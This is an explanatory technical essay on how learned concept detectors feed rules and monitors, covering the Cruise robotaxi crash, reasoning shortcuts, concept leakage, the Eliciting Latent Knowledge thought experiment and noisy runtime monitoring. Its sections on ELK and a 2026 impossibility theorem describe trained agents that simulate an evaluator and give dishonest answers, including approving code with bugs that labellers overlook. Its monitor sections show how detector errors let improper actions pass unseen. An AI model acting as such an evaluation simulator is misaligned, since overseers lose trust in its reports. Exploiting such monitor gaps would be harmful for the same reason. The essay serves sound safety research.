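Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes this second movement to the car's collision detection subsystem. After a crash, the subsystem chooses a response based on the other road users involved and the impact's location and apparent severity. Here it classified a frontal impact as lateral, so it chose "pull over out of traffic" when the car should have stayed where it was. The rule φ received the wrong concept but was not obviously at fault itself, since pulling over may be sensible after a scrape along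 the side of the car.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, traced the error further in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's public utilities regulator. The subsystem located an impact using the tracking data from just before it. By then the car's body was hiding most of the woman from the relevant lidar sensors. They detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, and the track placed her beside the car.

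A map error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the system did not accept the position as a place to stop.

The case is only partial evidence about learned translators. Neither the recall report nor Exponent describes the collision detection subsystem as learned. Exponent says the subsystem registered a collision when several data streams together exceeded a "dynamic threshold", and mentions deep learning for a different component, which predicted the movement of other road users. The crash still shows how a wrong concept can trigger a harmful response while the rest of the system works normally, which can happen with or without machine learning.

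Labels were unstable in San Francisco too, but this did not cause the dragging. After a collision, Cruise's system treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person, including objects it could not classify, so losing the "pedestrian" label made no difference to the response. This default did not protect against a wrong location. Uber's system had done nearly the opposite, treating an unclassified object as a stationary thing that it could ignore unless it was directly ahead.

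### What the Cruise car detected

Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. Cruise's cars monitored themselves for such faults and had five "degraded states", ranging from a minor malfunction that could wait until the end of the day to a total loss of the main driving system. That morning, the car involved in the crash had requested recalibration of a camera, and technicians had cleaned the sensors and run calibration tests. The self-monitoring had detected that the camera needed attention, but it did not detect that the system had the woman in the wrong place.

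Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, calls such problems functional insufficiencies rather than implementation defects. The parts may all work as built but still be inadequate for the situation, so a search for broken components will not find the problem.

The car had evidence of the error while it was dragging the woman. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The traction control activated as she resisted the car's movement. The car finally stopped because of a mismatch between the speed of the left rear wheel and the other wheels. This put it into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, and it came to rest three seconds later. Koopman says it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The wheel-speed check, presumably designed to find mechanical trouble, worked without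 any concept of a pedestrian.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but the car had already started to pull over about three seconds earlier. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision, even if it blocks traffic. Waiting would give a person time to notice the translator's error before the car acted on it, though it would not improve the translator itself.

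### How rare the error was

The recall covered 950 units of the driverless software, all of which had the defect. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision every three and a half months at the higher rate, or about every three years at the lower. A million-mile road test would have had a 1% to 10% chance of encountering one. Cruise made its estimate after the crash, by reviewing past driving data and running simulations for about three weeks.

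To fix the problem, Cruise updated the subsystem's software. The company said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. This is evidence about one known case and gives little indication of how the subsystem would handle other unusual collisions.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. It had examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved a collision. The closure does not show that the update would have worked over tens of millions of miles.

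### Official action in 2026

Recent cases involving Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several US cities, raise similar questions, but there is not yet a comparable official finding about the cause. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a June recall after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that NHTSA began to examine in November whether an earlier software recall had been effective.

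The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to NHTSA, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

An open query has not yet reached a finding, and closer scrutiny after the first recall may have led to more reports. It is also unclear from the incidents which component was at fault. A car might pass a stopped school bus because its perception system missed the extended stop sign, or because it detected the sign correctly and then applied a faulty rule. Investigators could tell which happened from a log like the one from Tempe, which records both the concepts the system produced and what the car did.

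## Whether a concept's label means what it says

Investigators can use a log of a translator's outputs to explain an accident only if the concept names in the log are right. An entry of "red light" misleads them if a pedestrian triggered it. Grounding is the match between a concept's name and what the translator's output for that concept tracks. A well-grounded translator can still make occasional errors, such as missing a pedestrian in fog, but in a badly grounded one the output called "pedestrian" reliably tracks something else.

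Bad grounding is hard to notice when the system's final answers are right. A car that stops for red lights and for pedestrians passes its road test, even if its network outputs "red light" for both. Grounding can fail behind correct answers in four ways:

- The translator swaps two concepts, so that the output called "pedestrian" tracks red lights and the output called "red light" tracks pedestrians.
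- An output carries information beyond its concept, and a later stage uses it. Researchers call this leakage.
- The vocabulary lacks a concept that the decision depends on, and the test data happen not to expose the gap.
- An output tracks what the people who labelled the data would believe, and in the test data those people were right.

### Two hazards that both mean "stop"

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates swapped concepts with a self-driving car. A network takes a dashcam image and outputs two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light". A fixed rule then stops the car if either is present. Labelling the concepts in every image is expensive, so the engineers label each image only with the correct action, "stop" or "go". Training adjusts the network until applying the rule to its outputs gives the right actions. The name "pedestrian"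 is just a symbol in the rule, and nothing in this procedure connects the output with that name to pedestrians.

Suppose the network learns the two concepts the wrong way round. The table shows the result under the ordinary rule and under a second rule for ambulances, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for a pedestrian.

| Scene | Output of the swapped translator | Action under the ordinary rule | Action under the emergency rule | Correct action in an emergency |
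|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go | go |
| red light only | pedestrian only | stop | stop | go |
| pedestrian only | red light only | stop | go | stop |
| both | both | stop | stop | stop |

The ordinary rule gives the right action in every row, so the swap causes no errors in training. Under the emergency rule, the ambulance waits at a red light when the road is empty and drives on when a pedestrian is in the road.

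### Reasoning shortcuts

A reasoning shortcut is a way of getting the final labels right through wrong concepts. For the formal definition, let the translator give each possible combination of concepts c a probability p(c | x). The probability of a label y is then the total for all the combinations that lead to y:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all c with φ(c) = y

Training maximises the label likelihood, the average logarithm of p(y | x) for the correct labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a system's label likelihood is the highest the network could reach, but its concept probabilities differ from the true ones. This is possible because p(y | x) is a sum that does not depend on how the probability is divided among its terms. For an image of a pedestrian, a network that puts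 all its probability on "red light only" gives "stop" a probability of 1, as a correct network would.

Marconato and colleagues count shortcuts by describing each one as a map α from the true combination of concepts to the combination the translator outputs. The map must satisfy φ(α(c\*)) = φ(c\*) for every combination in the training data, and it is a shortcut if it changes any combination. In the driving example, only one combination means "go", so α must map it to itself. Three combinations mean "stop", and α can send each of them to any of the three. This gives 3³ = 27 maps with perfect label accuracy, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. Adding a third hazard that also means "stop" gives seven "stop" combinations and 7⁷ = 823,543 maps, only one of which is correct.

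These are counts of what a sufficiently flexible network could learn, not probabilities. A network may still learn the intended concepts. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications, but they cite many studies that found shortcuts on standard benchmarks.

All 27 maps give the same action in every possible scene, so a test of actions alone can't tell them apart, even with unlimited data that covers every combination of hazards. Marconato and colleagues also present a theorem by Yang and colleagues (2024), which states that if some label in the data fits more than one combination, and nothing limits what the network can learn, then there is a translator with zero label risk and unbounded concept risk. (Risk here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the translator gives to the truth.) Confidence scores don't help much either,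 because these systems tend to be very confident about badly grounded concepts.

### Which remedies help

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. If the engineers in the driving example add concept labels to images that show only a pedestrian, α must map that combination to itself too, and 9 of the 27 maps remain. Also labelling images that show only a red light leaves 3, and labelling those that show both leaves just the correct map. So in the worst case, the engineers have to label every ambiguous combination, which soon becomes impractical as concepts are added. Fewer labels are enough if the network's design forces it to detect a pedestrian in the same way whatever else is in the image.

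Training the translator on the ordinary and emergency rules together also helps. A red light alone then has a different pair of correct actions from a pedestrian alone, so the swap no longer fits. Four maps still fit, three of them wrong. The wrong maps never miss a pedestrian, and their only mistakes are about whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present, which makes no difference to either rule.

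Engineers can sometimes add a fact to the rule. Marconato and colleagues suggest stating that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If the training data include scenes with a pedestrian next to a green light, a network that outputs "red light" for the pedestrian would then contradict the rule in those scenes.

Some evidence suggests that very few concept labels can be enough. Galván-López and colleagues trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits, labelled only with their sum. A sum of 10 fits nine different pairs, which leaves plenty of room for shortcuts. They then added one labelled image of each digit, and the network classified new digits by their similarity to these examples. Digit accuracy was 96%, against 27% for an earlier method without labelled examples. On small Sudoku boards of handwritten digits, it was 99% against 32%.

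Handwritten digits are an easy case because one 7 looks much like another, while pedestrians vary far more. Marconato and colleagues compiled a comparison of remedies in which concept labels and labelled examples of this kind eliminated shortcuts on digit arithmetic and two benchmarks of synthetic scenes, but neither did so on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images.

Methods that need no concept labels mostly prevent a network from merging concepts. For example, engineers can require a second network to reconstruct the image from the concepts, which is impossible if 2s and 4s produce the same output. A network that consistently labels 2s as 4s and 4s as 2s still passes this test, because the swap loses no information. Engineers can also train several networks and compare their concepts. Disagreement suggests that at least one network has learned a shortcut, but networks that agree may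 all have learned the same one.

This problem mainly affects translators that learn concepts indirectly, from the final labels. Engineers usually train an activation probe for "cyber-offensive request" directly on examples labelled with that concept, so a swap would show up at once as low accuracy on held-out examples.

### Leakage

The same is true of a concept bottleneck model trained on concept labels. But a concept output can be accurate and still carry information about things other than its concept.

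In the knee x-ray model, the second network grades the arthritis from the first network's outputs. Suppose the first network gives "bone spur" a score of 0.6 when the arthritis is moderate and 0.9 when it is severe. Both scores count as "yes", so if both images show a bone spur, the concept accuracy is perfect. But the second network can still grade the severity from the score. A radiologist who sees "bone spur: yes" will assume that the grade is based on the bone spur, when it is actually based on something else in the image.

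Such a code can develop when engineers train both networks jointly, because training then also adjusts the first network to reduce errors in the grade. Researchers noticed the problem soon after Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) recounts two findings from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence an output, to show that an accurate concept predictor may rely on parts of the image unrelated to the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores let the second network exploit information about other concepts or the task. Sinha and Zhang describe a later experiment in which Raman and colleagues masked the part of an image that contained a concept. The models still output values for some completely hidden concepts.

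Espinosa Zarlenga uses mutual information to define two kinds of leakage. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Here, Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's output for it, and Y is the correct final answer.

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The output contains more information about the answer than the true concept does.
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The output contains more information about another concept than the true concept does.

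*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer relate to the images or the answers, and then retraining the model. If the model's predictions depend on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% on a dataset with ten classes. The paper's own model shows no sign of leakage in the tests, but a "label-free" model leaks strongly because its final stage predicts the class from continuous concept scores.

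A model can have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to make decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, with one training run each. On its measure of task leakage, a standard concept bottleneck model scores 0.052 and a probabilistic version 0.108. A design called ECBM scores only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so very little information leaks through them.

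The obvious fix for leakage is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" models as imposing an ad hoc limit on the information. They can't use the difference between 0.6 and 0.9. How much this hurts performance depends on whether the named concepts are enough for the task. Leakage is probably a smaller problem for handwritten rules than for a learned second stage, because a rule such as "refuse if 'creating content' and 'personal information' are both present" can't learn a code hidden in the scores.

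### Missing concepts

Concept sets are often incomplete, meaning that someone who knew the true value of every concept in the set still could not determine the right answer. Espinosa Zarlenga's example is a classifier that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales.

Most of the errors considered so far make g(x) differ from c\*. When the vocabulary lacks a needed concept, φ(c\*) can be wrong even if the translator is perfect. Suppose a monitor checks that every payment has an approval, and its vocabulary includes "approval given" but not "approval withdrawn". It works perfectly on test data that contains no withdrawn approvals. When a customer approves a payment and then cancels it, "approval given" is still true and the payment goes through. Uber's system in Tempe had a similar gap, because it did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were outside a crosswalk.

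Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are normally incomplete in practice, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. Other AI models can generate concepts automatically, but the resulting systems still tend to be less accurate than networks without a concept layer, which indicates that their concept lists are also incomplete.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues for allowing some leakage, because a model without it has to be inaccurate when the named concepts are insufficient. Designers may therefore add a side channel of unnamed values that the second stage can use. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this leakage benign if it meets two conditions, "sufficiency" and "localisation". Sufficiency means that the side channel contains whatever the image reveals about the answer that the concepts do not. Localisation means that the information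 about each named concept stays in that concept's own output. To encourage this, designers can train the model to give good answers when every concept has its true value.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, show that these conditions do not guarantee that correcting a concept will help. To see how a correction can do harm, suppose the knee model computes

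grade = 1 + (1 if there is a bone spur) + z

where z comes from the side channel. The first network tends to miss bone spurs on dark x-rays, and the side channel has learned to compensate by setting z = 1 on them. For a dark x-ray with a bone spur, the model computes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, which is the right grade. A radiologist notices the missing spur and corrects it. The model now computes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so a correct observation by the radiologist has made the grade wrong.

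Verghese and colleagues prove that the expected harm can be as large as one likes, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by an arbitrarily small amount. They also point out that a model may have hundreds of concepts, of which a reviewer will correct only a few. Training the model to do well when every concept is correct does not reliably prevent harm from such partial corrections, so they add a penalty for any increase in error along a sequence of corrections. In their experiments, using both training objectives substantially reduced the harm.

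Their results undermine the assumption that a human reviewer's corrections to concepts can only improve the outcome. But they do not refute Espinosa Zarlenga's main point, because removing the side channel would leave the model without information it needs. If the vocabulary is incomplete, a designer has to choose between decisions made without relevant information and decisions that the named concepts do not fully explain.

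### Labels that follow appearances

Labelling more concepts helps with swaps and with gaps in the vocabulary, but only if the labels are right. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and gave positive feedback. A detector for "ball grasped" trained on these judgements could instead learn to detect "ball looks grasped from the camera's position", which matches "ball grasped" whenever appearances are accurate.

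*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), develops this problem into a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating the vault's equipment, and the owners watch through a camera. To choose its actions, the system uses a predictor, a network that predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. A burglar could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. The camera image would look normal, but the predictor's internal state might still represent the theft.

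To use that information, the owners train another network, called the reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state and a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" and outputs an answer. The reporter is a concept translator, with the internal state as x and "diamond in the vault" as the concept. The owners hope for a direct translator, which finds the internal state's representation of the diamond and answers from it. They might instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the camera would conclude and answers with that.

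| Event | Camera image | Person's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing happens | diamond | in the vault | in the vault | in the vault |
| a burglar takes the diamond in full view | no diamond | gone | gone | gone |
| a burglar takes the diamond behind a picture | diamond | in the vault | gone | in the vault |

The argument that training cannot separate the two reporters has four premises:

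1. The training answers come from people who can see only the camera image.
2. Those people are right in every training case, because the owners leave out any case that might involve tampering.
3. The predictor's internal state contains enough information to work out both where the diamond is and what a person at the camera would conclude.
4. The training score depends only on whether the reporter's answer matches the person's.

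The truth and the person's conclusion are the same throughout the training data (premise 2). Each reporter can give the matching answer every time (premise 3), and both then get a perfect score (premise 4). The reporters would answer differently about the hidden theft, but nobody could label that case correctly (premise 1). If the owners included it by mistake, they would label it "in the vault", which would favour the human simulator.

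A second camera would let the owners label more cases correctly. But the human simulator would then simulate a better-informed person, and the two reporters would still agree in every case that this person judges correctly. As with the swapped hazards, different translators fit the same labels. A few concept labels break the tie in the driving example, but they don't here because both reporters fit them.

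### The 2026 impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a theorem about any agent that answers questions. The paper calls an answer honest if it is the most probable value under the agent's own model of the world, so an honest answer can be false. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions (kinds of situation) if it earns the highest possible expected score on each of them. During training, an evaluator scores an answer 1 if it matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator.

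The theorem has these conditions:

- The training score follows the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions.
- The evaluator does make mistakes on at least one other distribution.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions. In other words, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

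Under these conditions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model of the world has the same variables as the real environment, and that the agent is not mistaken about what it directly observes. Each question is about the value of one variable, and the developers and the agent agree on which variable that is.

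The proof uses an agent that aims to match the evaluator everywhere. This agent gets the highest possible score in training because the evaluator's best guess is also the correct best guess on the training distributions. An indifferent training method may therefore produce this agent, which repeats the evaluator's mistakes on any distribution where the evaluator makes them.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it gives no probability of failure and is compatible with training that produces honest agents almost every time. Its conclusion follows almost immediately from the indifference condition, because if training may produce any agent with a top score, and the simulator has a top score, then training may produce the simulator. The theorem is mainly useful for identifying what a solution has to change. Training must favor the honest agent on some basis other than its answers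 on the training distributions.

A companion theorem has a stronger conclusion. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent could learn to predict, then, under some technical conditions, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether code is correct, and the person who labels the code regularly overlooks one type of bug. The model with the highest score will approve code with that bug, because the labels mark it as correct. Random mistakes do not have this effect, since the model cannot learn to predict them. This theorem may be the more serious result in practice because human labels contain systematic mistakes, although no real model reaches the highest possible score.

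### Replies to the argument

In practice, training a neural network tends to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well, often the simpler ones. A direct translator could be much simpler than a human simulator if the predictor already represents where the diamond is, because the translator only has to read that off, while the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about camera images. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider this argument but answer that it may fail for more advanced systems. As the predictor's model of the world becomes more complicated and less like a human's, the translation becomes more complicated too, while the person to be simulated stays the same.

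The reply is stronger for activation probes, many of which are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a threshold. A weighted sum cannot carry out an elaborate simulation of a human observer, but it can read off the result of one. A language model trained on human writing may well represent what people would believe about a situation, and a linear probe could pick up that representation as easily as one of what is true.

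Lang and Forré offer a theoretical reason for interest in linear translations. They suggest modelling evaluators' beliefs to interpret their feedback. For example, if an evaluator praises a robot hand that is only in front of a ball, engineers who know the evaluator thinks the hand is holding the ball can attribute the praise to grasping. The engineers won't know exactly which features people have in mind, but Lang and Forré prove that a substitute set of features can represent everything the true set can if a linear map translates the substitute into the human features and agrees with what people believe about each observation. If a further condition rules out ambiguity, the substitute is good enough to recover what people value. They propose looking for such features in the internal representations of large models, but the theorem does not show that training produces a suitable linear translation.

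Another reply is that people can often find out the truth later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and then confirmed with a telescope in 1846. Someone can check a detector for "payment approved" against the bank's records, and a surveyor can measure where a pedestrian was standing. For these concepts, engineers can base their labels on the facts instead of an observer's impression, and include cases where the impression was wrong. The argument from the vault is most worrying for concepts that nobody can check afterwards, such as whether a model intends to deceive its users.

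All of these replies assume that the system represents the concept. Friedl and colleagues build this into their theorem by giving the agent and the developers the same variables, and they leave the alternative, ontology mismatch, to future work. Suppose the predictor tracks individual atoms and has no variable for diamonds. A direct translator would need a definition of "the diamond is in the vault" in terms of atoms. Such a definition is easy to apply when nobody has touched the diamond, but if the burglar has replaced half of its atoms with others, the predictor's model may not determine whether the diamond is still there. The human simulator would still say that it is, because a person watching the camera would say so.

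## Errors that repeat or persist in event detection

A well-grounded detector can still miss some events or report events that never happened. Checking a rule about the order of events requires memory, and an error that enters the memory can spoil many later verdicts. If each verdict depended only on the detector's latest output, such an error would spoil only one.

### A rule with a memory

A monitor can run a temporal rule as a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as events arrive. The rule that no payment may come before approval needs three states. The automaton starts in "waiting". An approval moves it to "satisfied", and a payment without approval moves it to "violated". It then stays in that state, because later events cannot change whether the approval or the payment came first.

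The automaton's state is its only record of the past, so one wrong label can have a lasting effect. After a false approval, the automaton accepts every later payment. After a missed approval, the next proper payment permanently moves it to "violated".

Other automata can move back and forth between states. Suppose a rule allows payments only while an approval is in force, and the customer may withdraw the approval at any time. The automaton switches between "approved" and "not approved", and raises an alarm if a payment arrives while it is in the "not approved" state. In the trace below, the detector misses only the withdrawal at step 3.

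| Step | Event | Detector's output | Correct state | Automaton's state | Correct response | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approval | approval | approved | approved | none | none |
| 2 | payment | payment | approved | approved | none | none |
| 3 | withdrawal | nothing | not approved | approved | none | none |
| 4 | payment | payment | not approved | approved | alarm | none |
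| 5 | payment | payment | not approved | approved | alarm | none |
| 6 | payment | payment | not approved | approved | alarm | none |

The detector gets five of the six events right, including all of the last three, but the monitor misses every improper payment. The automaton returns to the correct state only if the customer gives a new approval or the detector detects a second withdrawal. A customer who has already withdrawn approval has little reason to give a new one or to repeat the withdrawal.

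A series of improper payments normally gives a monitor several chances to catch one. If a check judged each of three improper payments separately, with an independent 5% chance of missing each, the probability of missing all three would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But an automaton that relies on a detector to register the withdrawal of approval misses all three payments if the detector misses that one event. If the detector misses 5% of withdrawals, the probability of this is one in 20.

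Alamdari and colleagues use progression instead of an automaton. After each step, their monitor rewrites the rule to state what the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, "pick something up and later put it down" becomes "put it down" once the detector has reported the pick-up. The rewritten rule serves the same purpose as the automaton's state, so it preserves errors in the same way.

Because an error by the labelling function can make a verdict permanent, Alamdari and colleagues also offer a variant that restores the original rule after every "violated" or "satisfied" verdict. This lets monitoring continue after a false alarm, but it does not recover a missed event. If the detector misses a customer's only approval, the monitor flags the first payment, resets, and then flags the second. In the trace above, the monitor would never reset because it does not report a violation.

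### Three ways to track the state

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), is a general study of this problem. A reward machine is an automaton whose state changes determine the rewards a learning agent receives. Earlier experiments by Nodari and Cerutti had shown that existing algorithms for reward machines were brittle when event labels contained errors, but offered no solution. Other researchers had proposed solutions for particular settings without examining how well they worked more generally.

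The setting has four parts: an environment, a reward machine, the true labelling function and an imperfect detector. The true labels determine the rewards, which the agent receives during training. Once training is over, the agent has only its own observations and the detector's output, so it has to estimate the machine's current state. Li and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

- **Face value.** The agent treats the detector's best guess as true and moves the automaton accordingly.
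- **Independent updating.** The agent keeps a probability for every state and updates it at each step, treating the detector's errors at different steps as unrelated.
- **Dependence modelling.** A separate model learns to predict the probability of each state directly from the whole history, so it can take account of errors that occur together.

For independent updating, let bₜ(u) be the probability that the automaton is in state u at time t, and let Pₜ(σ) be the probability the detector gives to the set of events σ. Then

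bₜ(u) = Σ bₜ₋₁(u′) · Pₜ(σ)

where the sum covers every earlier state u′ and every σ that would move the automaton from u′ to u. This looks like a clear improvement on taking labels at face value, since it carries the detector's uncertainty forward. But the multiplication is only right if each output is fresh evidence.

The paper's gold-mining example shows what goes wrong under independent updating. A robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It gives one grid cell a 0.3 probability of containing gold. Independent updating treats each dig in that cell as having a separate 0.7 chance of yielding no gold, so after k digs the robot's probability of having found gold is 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

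| Digs in the same cell | Independent updating | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The correct probability stays at 0.30 because the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so if the first dig yielded pyrite, the next nine will too.

A payment monitor could make the same mistake. Suppose a customer writes an ambiguous sentence, and the detector gives it a 0.3 probability of being an approval. If the detector rereads the conversation after every message and the monitor counts each reading as new evidence, ten readings of the same sentence raise the probability of approval to 0.97, and the monitor would let a payment through.

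Independent updating can also fail to use better evidence when it arrives. Suppose a condition has either held from the start or never held, with equal probability, and the automaton moves permanently to a new state if it holds. The first observation is uninformative, so half the probability moves to the new state. The second observation shows that the condition never held. The correct probability of the new state is now zero, but the automaton has no transition out of that state, so the estimate cannot fall below one half whatever the detector outputs.

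Li and colleagues prove that, with an ideal detector, all three methods can give the right probabilities if the agent can observe the whole environment, but only dependence modelling always can if the agent observes just part of it.

### What the agents learned to do

Li and colleagues tested the methods on the gold-mining problem and three more complex simulations. In Traffic Light, an agent drives along a road to collect a package and bring it home, and is penalised for running a red light. In Kitchen, it must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house, but cannot see which ones need doing until it enters the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a robot car must read the name of a colour, touch only the pillar of that colour, and then drive through a portal.

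For these three simulations, the researchers trained neural networks as detectors, each on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour. They compared the agents with an "oracle" agent that had the true labels, and with an agent that had a memory of past observations but did not use the reward machine. Dependence modelling performed about as well as the oracle in every environment, while the other two methods sometimes worked well and sometimes led to strange behaviour. The memory-only agent made little progress in any environment, which is evidence that a formal rule can be useful even with an unreliable detector.

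| Environment | Face value | Independent updating | Dependence modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs in a nearby pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders around outside the kitchen | enters and does the chores |
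| Colour Matching | completes the task | completes the task | completes the task |

The agent that reversed through the junction had only a forward-facing camera, so it could not see the light while reversing. The chance of a red light was usually below one half, so the detector's best guess was that no violation had occurred. Treating that guess as certain ignored the remaining chance of a violation. Training did apply the true penalty for running a red light, but only when the agent got home, and the agent still learned to reverse.

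In Kitchen, each chore had a one-third chance of already being done. Independent updating treated this as a new chance at every step, so the estimated probability that a chore had been done at some point rose to 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps. After ten steps outside the kitchen, it was 98%, and the agent had no reason to go in. The face-value agent did better because its detector predicted that no chore was done, so it went into the kitchen to look.

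More training data would not have solved these problems. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the researchers kept training the detectors on data from the agents' own behaviour, but the observations still lacked the information the detectors needed. Colour Matching was easier because an agent could remove the uncertainty itself. The detectors were least certain when the car was near the distance at which it counted as touching a pillar, and the agents learned to drive closer to the pillar.

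Dependence modelling needs training histories labelled with the automaton's true state, and Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn. Each model is also specific to one automaton, so an operator who changed a rule would have to train a new model. This removes one of the main advantages of writing rules in terms of concepts.

### Learning the rule from noisy events

Li and colleagues assume someone has already specified the automaton. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduces Prob-IRM, which learns the automaton from noisy event labels. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) extends the method from small grids to environments with continuous states.

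Prob-IRM first works out how likely each detection is to be correct. In one example, a robot on a grid of 108 cells has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. Two cells have coffee machines. The coffee sensor fires in 99% of cases where there is a machine and stays silent in 99% of cases where there isn't. When it fires, the probability that there really is a machine is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

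About a third of the detections are false, because cells without a coffee machine are much more common. There is only one office cell, so with an equally good sensor, only 48% of office detections would be correct. Despite the two 99% figures, an automaton that treated every detection as correct would often change state when it should not.

Prob-IRM then samples many possible event sequences from these probabilities and searches for a small automaton that accounts for most of them. The search penalizes an automaton for each sequence it gets wrong and for its size. The agent trains with the chosen automaton, and if it produces a run that the automaton probably misclassifies, the system learns a new one. In the 2026 experiments, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents with handcrafted automata, and better than a recurrent neural network that learned from the history alone.

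The learner in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* can ignore an infrequent sequence as noise, which is awkward for safety monitoring because the important sequences are often rare. The method generates extra examples from the current automaton so that the system does not forget valid but rare behaviour it has already learned. These examples can't include a kind of violation that the automaton has never represented.

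Prob-IRM also relies on a signal from outside the detector that shows with certainty when a run has ended and whether it succeeded. A human supervisor, for instance, could provide this signal, which can reveal that an automaton is wrong. A payment monitor would have a similar signal if someone compared each completed run with the bank's records.

Repeated errors remain a problem because sampling draws the events at each step separately. If a sensor gives a false event a probability of 0.3 ten times at the same place, at least one of the ten draws will usually contain that event, as in the gold-mining example. Prob-IRM merges identical consecutive labels, but this removes only the duplicates and leaves the false event in the sequence.

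### Which rules survive which errors

Instead of estimating the state better, an engineer can choose rules that certain errors do not affect. Research on noisy runtime verification studies this for monitors that receive events over unreliable channels. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, mention messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order, and lost telemetry from unmanned aircraft that causes spurious readings. They define four basic corruptions of a sequence:

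- Repetition, or "stutter": a step occurs once but appears twice.
- Loss: a step disappears.
- Reordering: two neighbouring steps change places.
- Substitution, or "corruption": a different step appears in place of the real one.

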